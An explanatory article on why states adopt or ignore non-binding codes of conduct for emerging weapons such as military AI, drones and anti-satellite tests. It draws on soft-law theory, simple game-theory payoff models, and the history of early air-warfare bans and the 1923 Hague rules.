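# Voluntary codes of conduct for emerging military technologies: why states adopt or ignore them

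## What is a voluntary code of conduct for a weapon?

A voluntary code of conduct for a weapon is a written set of rules for building, testing, selling or using the weapon. The rules do not legally bind those who endorse them. Governments, panels of jurists and humanitarian organisations have written such codes for just over a century, often because a treaty was not achievable. An early code, from 1923, covered military aircraft, and later ones covered ballistic missiles, armed drones, cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence (AI).

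Lawyers class most of these texts as soft law, meaning norms that states agree to or accept without making them legally binding. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues call codes of conduct "soft regulation" and note that professions and businesses used them long before arms controllers did. A code that experts have drafted but no government has accepted is hardly soft law.

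The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, is now working on a definition of non-binding agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the version agreed by the Commission's drafting committee: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" allow for other legal effects. For example, a non-binding text may help a court interpret a treaty, and it may have force under a country's domestic law.

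### How a code differs from a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever the text is called. Whether a text is binding depends on whether the participants intended to bind themselves. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice did not treat the label "memorandum of understanding" as decisive.

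Drafters therefore use wording to show whether they intend a text to be binding. The United States told the Commission that it keeps "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts, and it objected to the Commission's phrase "non-binding agreement" for the same reason. Many codes also include a sentence denying legal force. Under the Commission's draft, such a sentence is normally sufficient evidence that the text is non-binding, though other clauses can contradict it. A single text can also contain both binding and non-binding provisions. One example raised in the Commission's debates is the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, which by its own terms is non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance (Santalova, 2026, *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*).

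Governments can attach great weight to a text without making it legally binding. In 1975 the leaders of thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, sixty pages on European security, economic cooperation and human rights, and declared their determination to act on it. Schachter recounts in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that they also had Finland inform the UN that the Act did not qualify for registration as a treaty. US federal regulations (eCFR) give the Act as their example of a document that has political or moral weight but is not an international agreement.

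Anyone can write a voluntary code, whereas only states and international organisations can conclude treaties, which they negotiate through authorised representatives. A code's author could be a commission of jurists, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, which drafts and promotes the humanitarian rules of war), or a single foreign ministry.

Joining a code is also easier than joining a treaty. Some treaties allow a state to consent by signature alone, but many require ratification, a further formal act that usually follows domestic approval. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must already refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose. To join a code, a government only has to endorse it by publicly stating that it supports the text. In the United States, the executive can do this without a vote in Congress. If the code is likely to significantly affect foreign policy,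 US law requires the government to send the text to Congress and, with some exceptions, publish it, but only after endorsing it.

The legal difference between a treaty and a code is clearest after a breach. Every treaty in force binds its parties, and a serious violation can entitle the others to suspend or end it. The Vienna Convention makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, which remain binding on one side even if the other violates them. When a state breaks a code, no one can claim compensation or take the breach to court. Schachter added that endorsers are still not free to act as if the code did not exist. By endorsing it, they have accepted that its subject is no longer purely their own affair, and the other endorsers may protest if they break it.

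Treaty enforcement is itself weak, so it is less clear how much this difference matters on the battlefield. Kosirnik, a senior ICRC lawyer, wrote in *The 1977 Protocols* (1997) that courts prosecute and convict few war criminals because states neglect their duty to search for them.

### Four kinds of code

An expert draft is a text that specialists write and then offer to governments. The ICRC's Draft Rules of 1956, which sought to limit the dangers of war for civilians, are the main historical example. Such a draft has no endorsers when it appears. It depends on governments to adopt it, and they can ignore it without voting against it.

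Governments issue political declarations themselves, and other states endorse them one by one. The United States unveiled its declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) report in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November of that year. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the declaration. Its measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

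Guidelines adopted in the UN apply, at least on paper, to every member state, not only to willing ones. In 2015 the General Assembly agreed that all states should follow eleven voluntary norms on the use of information technology. In 2020 Persi Paoli and colleagues ranked these norms as the highest multilateral achievement so far on digital technology and security.

A unilateral pledge requires no negotiation. One state announces a limit on its own conduct and invites others to do the same, as the United States did in April 2022 when it promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Each state that follows makes a separate pledge in its own words.

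### How a code can become law

A code can become customary law, which binds states, if they generally follow the practice it describes and regard it as obligatory. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) requires lawyers to prove these two elements separately. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. States must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit.

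According to the same text, a resolution cannot create customary law on its own, but it can serve as evidence of a rule or help one develop. Governments that follow a code while repeating that it does not bind them do not create customary law, because they must also accept the practice as a legal obligation. They would have to start expressing that acceptance in official statements, legal opinions or court decisions. A state that objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming is not bound by it.

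The more direct way to make a code's content binding is to negotiate a treaty at a diplomatic conference. Governments did this in 1977 for the protection of civilians from attack, a subject on which the ICRC had offered draft rules two decades earlier.

### The rules of war that codes repeat

Most codes for weapons restate parts of international humanitarian law, the binding law on how war is fought, including the protection of civilians. ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) lists distinction, proportionality and precautions as three basic rules for the conduct of fighting. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and are also customary law in both wars between states and civil wars.

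The principle of distinction requires warring parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The ICRC's *These are the three basic principles of IHL* adds that a person whose status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian.

Proportionality applies to an attack on a lawful target that will probably also harm civilians. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) gives the customary rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful. The attacker must compare the expected harm with the expected advantage before the attack, but the rule sets no number at which harm becomes excessive.

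The other two rules depend on precautions in practice. The British Red Cross says armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to them.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a block of flats. Distinction allows an attack on the depot but not on the flats. Proportionality rules out the attack if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the depot. The commander must also take precautions, which include checking that the building is a depot and considering whether to use a smaller bomb, attack at a different time or warn the residents.

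The effect of such passages depends on when the code was written. Kosirnik points out that the treaty rules on the conduct of hostilities did not change between 1907 and the Protocols of 1977. The drafters of 1923 and 1956 were trying to fill that gap. A modern code that repeats the three rules adds nothing to them, and a government that refuses to endorse it is still bound by them as customary law. Steene and Jenks likewise say that the 2023 declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations. The new content of such a text is in its provisions on testing, training and oversight.

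### What endorsement does and does not measure

A state's uptake of a code has three steps. The government endorses the code. It builds the code into national rules, such as military orders, manuals and purchasing requirements. Then it follows those rules when doing so means giving up something useful, such as data from a forbidden test.

A count of signatures measures only the first step, and measuring the second requires looking inside governments. Schachter argued that a political commitment should lead governments to instruct their officials and change laws or administration. These are often specific acts that an outsider can look for. The first paragraph of the 2023 declaration explicitly calls on states to follow through in this way by ensuring that their armed forces adopt and implement the measures.

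Each state that endorses the declaration also counts once in the total, although endorsement requires much more work from some states than from others. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems. The United States already had a directive requiring senior review of most autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) before formal development and again before fielding, so it could endorse that paragraph without changing its practice. A government with no such procedure had to create one.

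The same gap exists under binding treaties. Kosirnik reports that 148 states had joined Additional Protocol I by October 1997, but only 50 of them, about a third, had made the separate declaration that lets its fact-finding commission investigate them.

The third step is the hardest to observe, because compliance is weak evidence when it requires no sacrifice. A state with no missiles, for example, can follow a missile code without effort. Better evidence comes from cases where a government had a reason to break a commitment but kept it for years. Schachter cites a non-military example. In 1908, Japan informally agreed to restrict the emigration of labourers to the United States, which in return would not pass discriminatory exclusion laws. The two governments observed this arrangement for nearly two decades, although they probably did not consider it binding. It ended when Congress passed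 a discriminatory immigration law in 1924.

### The consensus rule

How a body makes decisions affects what a code can contain. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts the text of a treaty by a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Several disarmament forums work by consensus instead, including the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons for years.

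Consensus means adopting a text without a vote or a formal objection. The chair presents the text and asks whether any delegation objects, and if none does, the text passes. This doesn't require full agreement, since a delegation may dislike a text, let it through and explain its misgivings afterwards. But a single objection blocks the text, even if ninety-nine of a hundred states support it, whereas sixty-seven votes out of a hundred would be enough under the two-thirds rule.

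Negotiators can change a text to avoid an objection that nobody has yet raised. In the talks that led to the 1977 Protocols, they cut many provisions from the draft on civil wars so that it could, in Kosirnik's phrase, "pass the consensus test". In the last round they dropped rules on the conduct of hostilities, relief, medical missions and implementation. The final treaty had 28 articles, while its companion on wars between states had 102. Declining interest also contributed to the cuts. Many newly independent countries had cared most about the status of national liberation movements, and once the companion treaty had settled that point, few delegations still wanted a full set of rules for civil wars.

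Supporters of a blocked text can cut the disputed passage, wait, or move to a body that votes, such as the General Assembly. They can also issue the text as a political declaration, which no state can veto. But the states whose conduct most worries the others may decline to endorse it.

### The main codes

None of the texts below binds a state by its own force, though some repeat rules that bind states anyway.

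| Year | Code | Author | Subject | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Hague Rules of Air Warfare | Commission of jurists | Military aircraft | Expert draft, never a treaty |
| 1956 | Draft Rules on dangers to civilians | ICRC | Protection of civilians from attack | Expert draft, never a treaty |
| 2002 | Hague Code of Conduct | Group of states | Ballistic missiles | Political commitment |
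| 2015 | Norms of responsible state behaviour | UN expert group, then the General Assembly | Cyber operations | Voluntary UN norms |
| 2016 | Joint declaration on armed drones | United States and partners | Export and use of armed drones | Political declaration |
| 2019 | Eleven guiding principles | Parties to the CCW | Autonomous weapons | Non-binding principles |
| 2022 | Anti-satellite test pledge | United States | Destructive missile tests in space | Unilateral political pledge |
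| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | United States | Military AI and autonomy | Political declaration |
| 2023–2026 | Texts of the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Host and participating states | Military AI | Non-binding summit texts |

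## Why would a state sign a code nobody can enforce, or refuse one?

States routinely negotiate agreements and choose to make them legally unenforceable, even on matters they care about. Large companies rarely do this with important contracts. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) call this practice the central mystery of soft law. A treaty would make each government's promise more credible, and signing nothing would leave each government free, so an explanation has to cover why a government would prefer a code to either.

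### Why governments choose a code over a treaty

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that a government stakes its national reputation on keeping a treaty, and that governments choose informal agreements because their status is more ambiguous. Governments can reach such agreements quickly and quietly, avoid the politics of ratification, and later change or renounce them more easily. Informal agreements can also cover major issues, as when Washington and Moscow used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

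Quietness doesn't fit weapons codes well, because governments launch them at summits with published lists of endorsers. *Click-and-Commit World Order*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, describes a growing style of governance in which states, companies and cities make non-binding promises in public, often on online platforms. A government that joins a published list wants people to notice. Speed and easy exit, which are also part of Lipson's account, fit these codes better.

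Avoiding ratification is also only a partial explanation, because most governments face no serious legislative check on their power to make treaties, as Guzman and Meyer point out. Authoritarian rulers face none, parliaments on the British model usually approve what the executive wants, and a US president can conclude some binding agreements without Congress. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, allows for differences between states. Some governments want an informal body because domestic constraints rule out a formal one, or because their negotiators want to keep their independence. Others may want a formal body, and power then helps decide whose preference prevails. If the same holds for weapons codes, their legal form may reflect what the strongest participant could accept, whether or not it suits the problem.

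A text can also be soft in more than one way. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as precise, binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, interprets and applies. Softer arrangements weaken one or more of these elements, and Abbott and Snidal stress that governments, companies and activists often prefer them. The American anti-satellite pledge of 2022 is precise about the tests it rules out, but it isn't legally binding and no tribunal interprets or applies it. A treaty, by contrast, can be binding but vaguely worded.

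The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argues that negotiators trade a text's legal form against its substance. As Guzman and Meyer describe his argument, a state that agrees to make a text non-binding should be able to get stronger commitments in return, so a code may change behaviour more than a treaty would. This is plausible, but it assumes that at least one negotiator wants stronger commitments and has the leverage to get them. The 2023 declaration on military AI offers little support for the argument, because the United States could endorse its paragraph on senior review without changing its practice.

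One of the four explanations Guzman and Meyer propose concerns the losses from broken promises. When a company breaks a contract, a court makes it pay damages to the other company. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation, but the injured state gains nothing that offsets that loss. Heavier penalties prevent some breaches but increase the parties' combined loss from each one that still occurs.

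Suppose two states expect ten crises during the life of an agreement. In six, they would comply with either a code or a treaty. In one, they would comply only because a treaty carries a heavier penalty. In the other three, they would break either. A treaty then prevents one breach and increases the penalty for three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the prevented breach would have been. The theory implies that governments will prefer codes where they expect to break their promises under pressure whatever the legal form, and many wartime rules reasonably fit that description.

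Guzman and Meyer also argue that soft law lets leading states revise the rules by breaking them openly. Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India in 2005–2006 without first going to the group, and Congress changed American law in December 2006. The group's 45 members agreed to allow the trade in September 2008, although several had criticised the change. Guzman and Meyer present this as a flexible way to update rules when formal renegotiation could stall, but a weaker member could reasonably see it as a reason not to trust a code.

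All these theories have less evidence behind them than their influence suggests. Twenty years after Lipson published his insights, Koremenos (2011) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested them. Guzman and Meyer also support their explanations mostly with illustrative cases.

### What a code can change: a worked example

In a simple model, two rival states each decide whether to field a new weapon, and a code calls on both to refrain. The numbers below show how much one state values each outcome. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

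| The state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Break the code, large advantage | 5 | 1 |
| Break the code, small advantage | 2 | 1 |

With the large advantage, a state does better by breaking the code whatever its rival does. If the rival follows the code, the state gets 5 instead of 3, and if the rival breaks it, the state gets 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore break the code and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by following it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that a Dutch minister has also used for military AI.

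The small advantage produces an assurance game, in which each state wants to show restraint if the other does. If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and breaking the code is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, or when *p* is above 50%.

In the assurance game, a code can work without penalties by changing what each state expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival is 40% likely to hold back, breaking the code has a higher expected payoff (1.4) than restraint (1.2). If a public endorsement and some exchange of information raise that estimate to 60%, restraint becomes the better choice, with a payoff of 1.8 against 1.6. The code also has to define restraint clearly enough for each side to recognise it in the other.

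In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reassurance achieves nothing, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint prefers 5 to 3. Only a penalty for breaking the code can help. If the penalty falls on any state that breaks the code, it must exceed 2 to make restraint the better reply to a restrained rival, and 1 to make it the better reply to a rival that has broken the code. An expected penalty above 2 is therefore enough to make restraint the better choice in both cases.

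Guzman and Meyer calculate the expected penalty for a breach by multiplying the chance of being caught by the sanction. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the sanction has to exceed 4 to deter a breach. If they detect one in ten, it has to exceed 20, which is four times the best payoff in the table. The lower detection rate may be more realistic for a weapon that depends on software, which inspectors cannot count from a satellite.

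Other governments might instead punish a state only if it breaks the code while its rival is keeping it. A penalty of 3 reduces the payoff for doing so from 5 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. A code can help by giving outsiders a standard for judging who broke it first.

Rivals also meet repeatedly, so each can punish the other by abandoning restraint for a time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, model tariff treaties this way and value a payoff in the next round at 95% of the same payoff today. With that discount and the large advantage, a state that breaks the code gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round without restraint. One round of punishment means a loss of 1.9 in present terms, slightly too little to deter the breach, while two rounds mean a loss of 3.7, which is enough. If the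 breach goes unnoticed for three rounds, the gain grows to 5.7 and deterrence takes four rounds of punishment.

Governments do not know these numbers. They may disagree about whether a new weapon's advantage is a 5 or a 2, and a state that believes it is in an assurance game can be wrong. Guzman and Meyer note that this uncertainty is a reason to prefer a treaty, as a safeguard in case cooperation proves harder than expected.

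### Why good compliance may show little

In the 1990s a group of international lawyers and political scientists reported that states mostly comply with their agreements, with little enforcement. They attributed most failures to unclear wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters.

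They compare the argument to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in her district have lost 75% of their rehearsals, yet they make as few mistakes as those in a district without cuts, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their agreements, and they seldom spend years negotiating a text that they expect to break.

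Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain cuts above about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the cuts deepen.

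Downs and colleagues draw some of their evidence from arms control. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in 1979 but dropped the attempt to ratify it, and both superpowers then kept to its limits voluntarily for several years. They calculate that those limits still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, much as both sides had planned. They make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it.

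The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more of states, and they cheated on it. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, despite a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. The US government did not detect most Japanese violations and responded weakly to those it knew about.

Some deep agreements fit the theory less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and the later START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Neither had any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system soon disappeared, so nobody can say what the two sides would otherwise have built. That reply is weak for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed. Their thesis is safer as a warning about evidence than as a law. Crediting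 a code with good behaviour requires checking what its endorsers were already doing.

### Wide membership or demanding content

For the same reason, drafters face a trade-off between how many states endorse a code and how much it changes their conduct. Suppose forty states would endorse a code that calls for legal reviews they already conduct, and eight would endorse one that also forbids a useful test. The first version would change nobody's conduct, while the second would change the conduct of eight states, provided they were likely to run the test.

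Which states join can matter more than how many. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that a ban can hardly count as successful if most of the world ratifies it but the weapon's producers and users do not. In an assurance game, a relevant rival's endorsement raises confidence that it will show restraint. Breadth still has some value because it affects whether outsiders regard the rules as theirs. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none.

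Drafters sometimes start with vague rules that everyone can accept and try to make them more demanding later. Guzman and Meyer describe how this works when states authorise a tribunal or international organisation to interpret a binding rule. Its interpretations then shape what all parties expect, including those that would have refused stricter wording at the outset. Voluntary codes for weapons rarely create such a body, so the endorsers have to agree on any stricter version themselves.

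### Motives outside the payoff table

A government may sign for reasons unrelated to the weapon, such as pleasing an ally. States often accept terms they dislike in return for a concession elsewhere. Guzman and Meyer give the hypothetical example of Mexico accepting tougher environmental standards in exchange for better treatment of its migrants in the United States. A small state with no missiles or military AI programme gives up almost nothing by offering a powerful sponsor its endorsement.

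States with advanced programmes may want to shape the rules before their rivals do. An early text can define responsible conduct as the sponsor's existing procedures, and latecomers then have to argue against an established standard. Guzman and Meyer's account of the India deal suggests that leading states can keep this influence after the text is finished.

A state can also use a code to head off a treaty. A government that fears a ban on a weapon can offer a code and argue that negotiations are now unnecessary. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, criticise earlier scholars for treating hard and soft law almost exclusively as alternatives or complements, and show that the two often work against each other. The dispute over autonomous weapons offers some evidence on whether such codes really delay treaties. Chesterman sees a related habit among technology companies, which increasingly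 accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice.

Finally, endorsement can improve a government's reputation for free. The less a code requires, the cheaper this benefit becomes.

A government gets all these rewards for signing. They give it no added reason to keep the code afterwards, unless the ally or the public also watches what the government does.

### Why a government might refuse

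The most obvious reason to refuse a code is that the government expects the weapon to be useful. In the payoff table, the more useful the weapon, the larger the advantage of being the only state to have it. With an emerging technology, the government may not know how large that advantage will be, and it may refuse the code to keep its options open. A government that refuses for this reason does not necessarily plan to use the weapon.

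A government may also distrust the sponsor. It may doubt that the sponsor will restrain itself, and in the assurance game refusal is sensible if the government puts the chance of that restraint below the 50% threshold. Or it may expect the sponsor to reinterpret the code when the sponsor's interests change. More precise wording does little to reassure a government with either doubt, though it might accept the same text from a different sponsor.

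Other governments worry that a voluntary norm will become binding law. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, gives some support to this worry. It examined six weapons treaties, on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons, and found that less restrictive or less detailed agreements preceded all six. On the arms trade, a 1978 General Assembly resolution called attention to the need for negotiations, Nobel peace laureates proposed a code of conduct in 1997, and a binding treaty took effect in 2014.

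However, the group selected treaties that exist. Its sample leaves out codes that never led to a treaty, so it cannot show how often weak rules become strong ones. Several of the earlier agreements were themselves binding treaties, including the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on chemical and biological weapons. The cases show that weak rules can precede strong ones, but only the arms trade history involves a voluntary code in the strict sense. A cautious government might still refuse to sign a code, since even a small risk of a future ban matters if the weapon is valuable enough.

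A government that wants a treaty may refuse to sign a code because it considers the code too weak and fears that other states will treat the subject as closed. Domestic campaigners can push it to refuse. Raustiala argues that they usually demand binding agreements, partly because they believe these work better and partly because binding agreements give them more ways to influence policy. Guzman and Meyer doubt that experienced campaigners would insist on a treaty where a code would achieve more, though they have no data to settle the point.

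A count of non-signatories groups these governments together, but their stated reasons and their votes on a treaty covering the same weapon help distinguish them.

### When arms control has succeeded

The theories so far come mainly from trade, the environment and international organisations. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) draw instead on the history of weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, their study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties. The attempts include non-binding texts and tacit understandings as well as treaties. Scharre and Lamberth judge an attempt's success by how far it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used.

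Scharre and Lamberth build on two earlier models. Sean Watts lists six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, including its effectiveness, its novelty and how widely armed forces have deployed it. Crootof lists eight factors that affect bans. Both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important. Scharre and Lamberth group these factors under desirability and feasibility. The desirability of arms control is the balance between a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, its danger to civilians and its effect on political stability. Feasibility covers the practical conditions an agreement needs to last. Arms control has the best chance when both are high.

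| Criterion | What favours restraint | Case in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon offers no unique or decisive advantage | Nuclear weapons are too valuable for their owners to give up |
| Perceived horribleness | States see the harm as cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising | States banned permanently blinding lasers |
| Clarity | A simple line separates permitted from forbidden conduct | "No gas" left little room for interpretation |
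| Ability to comply | Forces can obey the rule in real fighting | Limits on submarine warfare did not last in wartime |
| Verification | States can see enough of each other's conduct | Weapons that states can build in secret may need formal inspections |
| Number of states | A few governments control the weapon | The superpowers concluded several Cold War treaties |

Chemical weapons show how the criteria combine. They have some military value because the threat of gas alone forces troops to fight in masks that restrict sight and breathing. Most states have still refrained from using them, because they consider the suffering excessive and fear that an enemy would reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime this fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armed forces. Their view fits the repeated-game explanation better than theories based on reputation.

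The CNAS study adds that success in arms control often depends on earlier success. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier, and old taboos on poison supported the modern rules on chemical and biological weapons. The resulting rules are not always logical, since states may use riot control agents against rioters at home but not against enemy soldiers.

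If horribleness depends partly on taboos that earlier rules helped to create, an analyst cannot easily score a new weapon before the rules exist. Scharre and Lamberth give their criteria no numerical weights, so an analyst can always attribute a failed agreement to whichever criterion looks worst in hindsight. They also drew the criteria from the same history they use them to explain, and have no separate cases to test them on. The problem that Downs and colleagues identified applies here as well, since a ban on a nearly useless weapon counts as a success. Scharre and Lamberth say that their criteria are not exhaustive and will help with new technologies only if the past is a useful guide.

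### Five expectations to test

Together, the theories and the criteria lead to five expectations about real codes. Each could turn out to be wrong.

1. Support from the main users of a weapon will fall as a code becomes more specific about that weapon. A demanding text that wins those states as easily as a vague one would count against this.
2. Endorsers will reliably keep promises that cost them little. They will keep costly ones mainly where rivals can see a breach and respond to it. Years of secret but costly restraint would be strong evidence to the contrary.
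3. A government's decision will depend on what it expects its rivals to do. It may therefore abandon a code whose wording has not changed, simply because it has lost confidence in another state.
4. Leading military powers will sponsor codes that match their existing practice, and their rivals will object to the sponsor as much as to the text. If those rivals also reject similar wording from a neutral author, the sponsor was probably not the obstacle.
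5. Governments that fear a binding ban will accept general principles more readily than regular reporting, review meetings or a mandate to negotiate. If they accept these follow-up measures without resistance, fear of hardening was not an important motive.

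## What became of the early rules for air warfare?

In 1899, when the only aircraft were balloons and primitive airships, governments banned bombing from the air for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, and a commission of jurists wrote new rules in 1923, after a war in which aircraft had bombed cities but usually missed their targets. None of these texts stopped the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Air forces made more use of the 1923 rules than of the earlier bans, even though the bans were treaties that bound the states that ratified them and the 1923 rules bound nobody.

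### Explosive bullets

The model for banning a weapon early was a treaty on rifle bullets. In the 1860s armies acquired bullets that exploded when they hit something hard, such as an ammunition wagon. By 1867 newer versions also exploded inside a human body. Russia offered to give up these bullets if other states did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. In the resulting declaration, the parties renounced explosive bullets "in case of war among themselves" (quoted in Finabel, 2026).

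Britain had insisted on that limit because it saw advanced weapons as a way to make up for its small army. The peoples it fought in its colonies were not parties, so it could still use explosive bullets against them.

The states that joined the St Petersburg Declaration have rarely challenged its ban on explosive bullets. But aircraft created a new use for these bullets as tracers, which show a gunner where the shots are going. The jurists who drafted the 1923 rules therefore wrote that any state could fire explosive tracers from or at an aircraft, even if it had joined the Declaration.

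### The ban on bombing from balloons

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or "by other new methods of similar nature", for five years. Ted Richard, a US military lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that the American delegate, Captain Crozier, thought balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs would hit people unconnected with the fighting and give the attacker no practical advantage. But Crozier expected balloons to improve, so he proposed a time limit.

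By the next conference, in 1907, steerable airships had arrived and aeroplanes were developing quickly. France, Germany and Italy had all ratified the 1899 ban, but they now had promising air programmes and opposed renewing it. Britain had refused the original ban but now supported renewal because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The ban's wording had hardly changed, so these reversals reflected the governments' new views about who would gain from bombing.

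Twenty-seven of the 44 states signed the renewed declaration, and twelve of those never ratified it. Its "solidarity clause" released every party as soon as a state outside the declaration joined the war. Garner (1924) explains in *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* that the ban therefore bound none of the belligerents in the First World War, not even those that had ratified it. He cites British government figures showing that German air raids had killed 1,284 non-combatants in England and injured 3,105 by February 1918.

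The 1907 conference also extended the existing ban on attacking undefended towns to attacks "by any means whatsoever", which included bombing. The rule suited ground warfare, because a town without troops or fortifications can surrender to an approaching army, which then has no need to shell it. A bomber cannot occupy a town, and in 1914 few defences could keep bombers out, so nobody could say with confidence which towns were "undefended" against aircraft.

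The balloon declaration is still formally in force because it runs until the end of a third peace conference that never met. The US Army repeated the ban in its 1940 manual but denied that it restricted modern military aircraft in attacks on armed forces or defended places. In May 1942 the War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The ban survived for over a century largely because balloons had little military value, but that may be changing. In 2025 Ukraine, which is not a party, used balloons carrying explosives to attack oil refineries in Russia. The United States and China are both parties, and one lawyer, Richard, recommends that Washington formally withdraw so that it can use such weapons without being accused of breaking its word.

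### What the 1923 rules said

Delegates at the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922 thought it impracticable to limit the number of military aircraft. They instead appointed a commission of jurists to decide whether the laws of war covered the methods of attack that had appeared since 1907. Delegations from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met in The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. Most of their technical advisers were military officers, and no country that had lost the First World War took part.

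The commission also dealt with radio, so the articles on bombing appear in the ICRC's text of the *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). Article 22 forbids bombing to terrorise civilians, injure non-combatants or destroy private property of no military character. Article 23 forbids bombing to extort money or supplies.

Article 24 replaced the old test of whether a town was defended with a test of what the bomber was aiming at. An attack is legitimate only if it is directed at a military objective, which the article defines as a target whose total or partial destruction "would constitute an obvious military advantage". It then gives a closed list:

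- military forces
- military works, establishments and depots
- important and well-known factories making arms, ammunition or other distinctly military supplies
- lines of communication or transport used for military purposes

The rules also depended on where the target was. An arms factory in a residential district far behind the front was a lawful target, but aircraft could not attack it if they could hit it only by bombing the residents indiscriminately. If the land battle reached the district and a large body of troops gathered there, the enemy could bomb the district itself, provided the troops were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. A state that violated Article 24 had to pay compensation.

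### What the jurists disputed

The hardest question was whether aircraft could bomb towns away from the battlefield. *Legal technologies* (2023), a study of the rules and the debate around them, describes the competing proposals. The Dutch and Japanese delegations wanted to ban such bombing entirely. Italy would have allowed attacks on military targets there if no civilians were harmed. The United States would have allowed them if the target's importance justified the danger to civilians. The final text let aircraft attack distant targets but banned indiscriminate bombing, and it kept the American balancing test for the area near the front.

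The delegates also disagreed about enforcement. Several drafts would have made airmen personally punishable as war criminals. The commission left this out of the rules, but its report said that states could still punish offenders. The Dutch proposed sending disputes over compensation to the Permanent Court of International Justice. The commission mentioned the idea in its report but took no further action.

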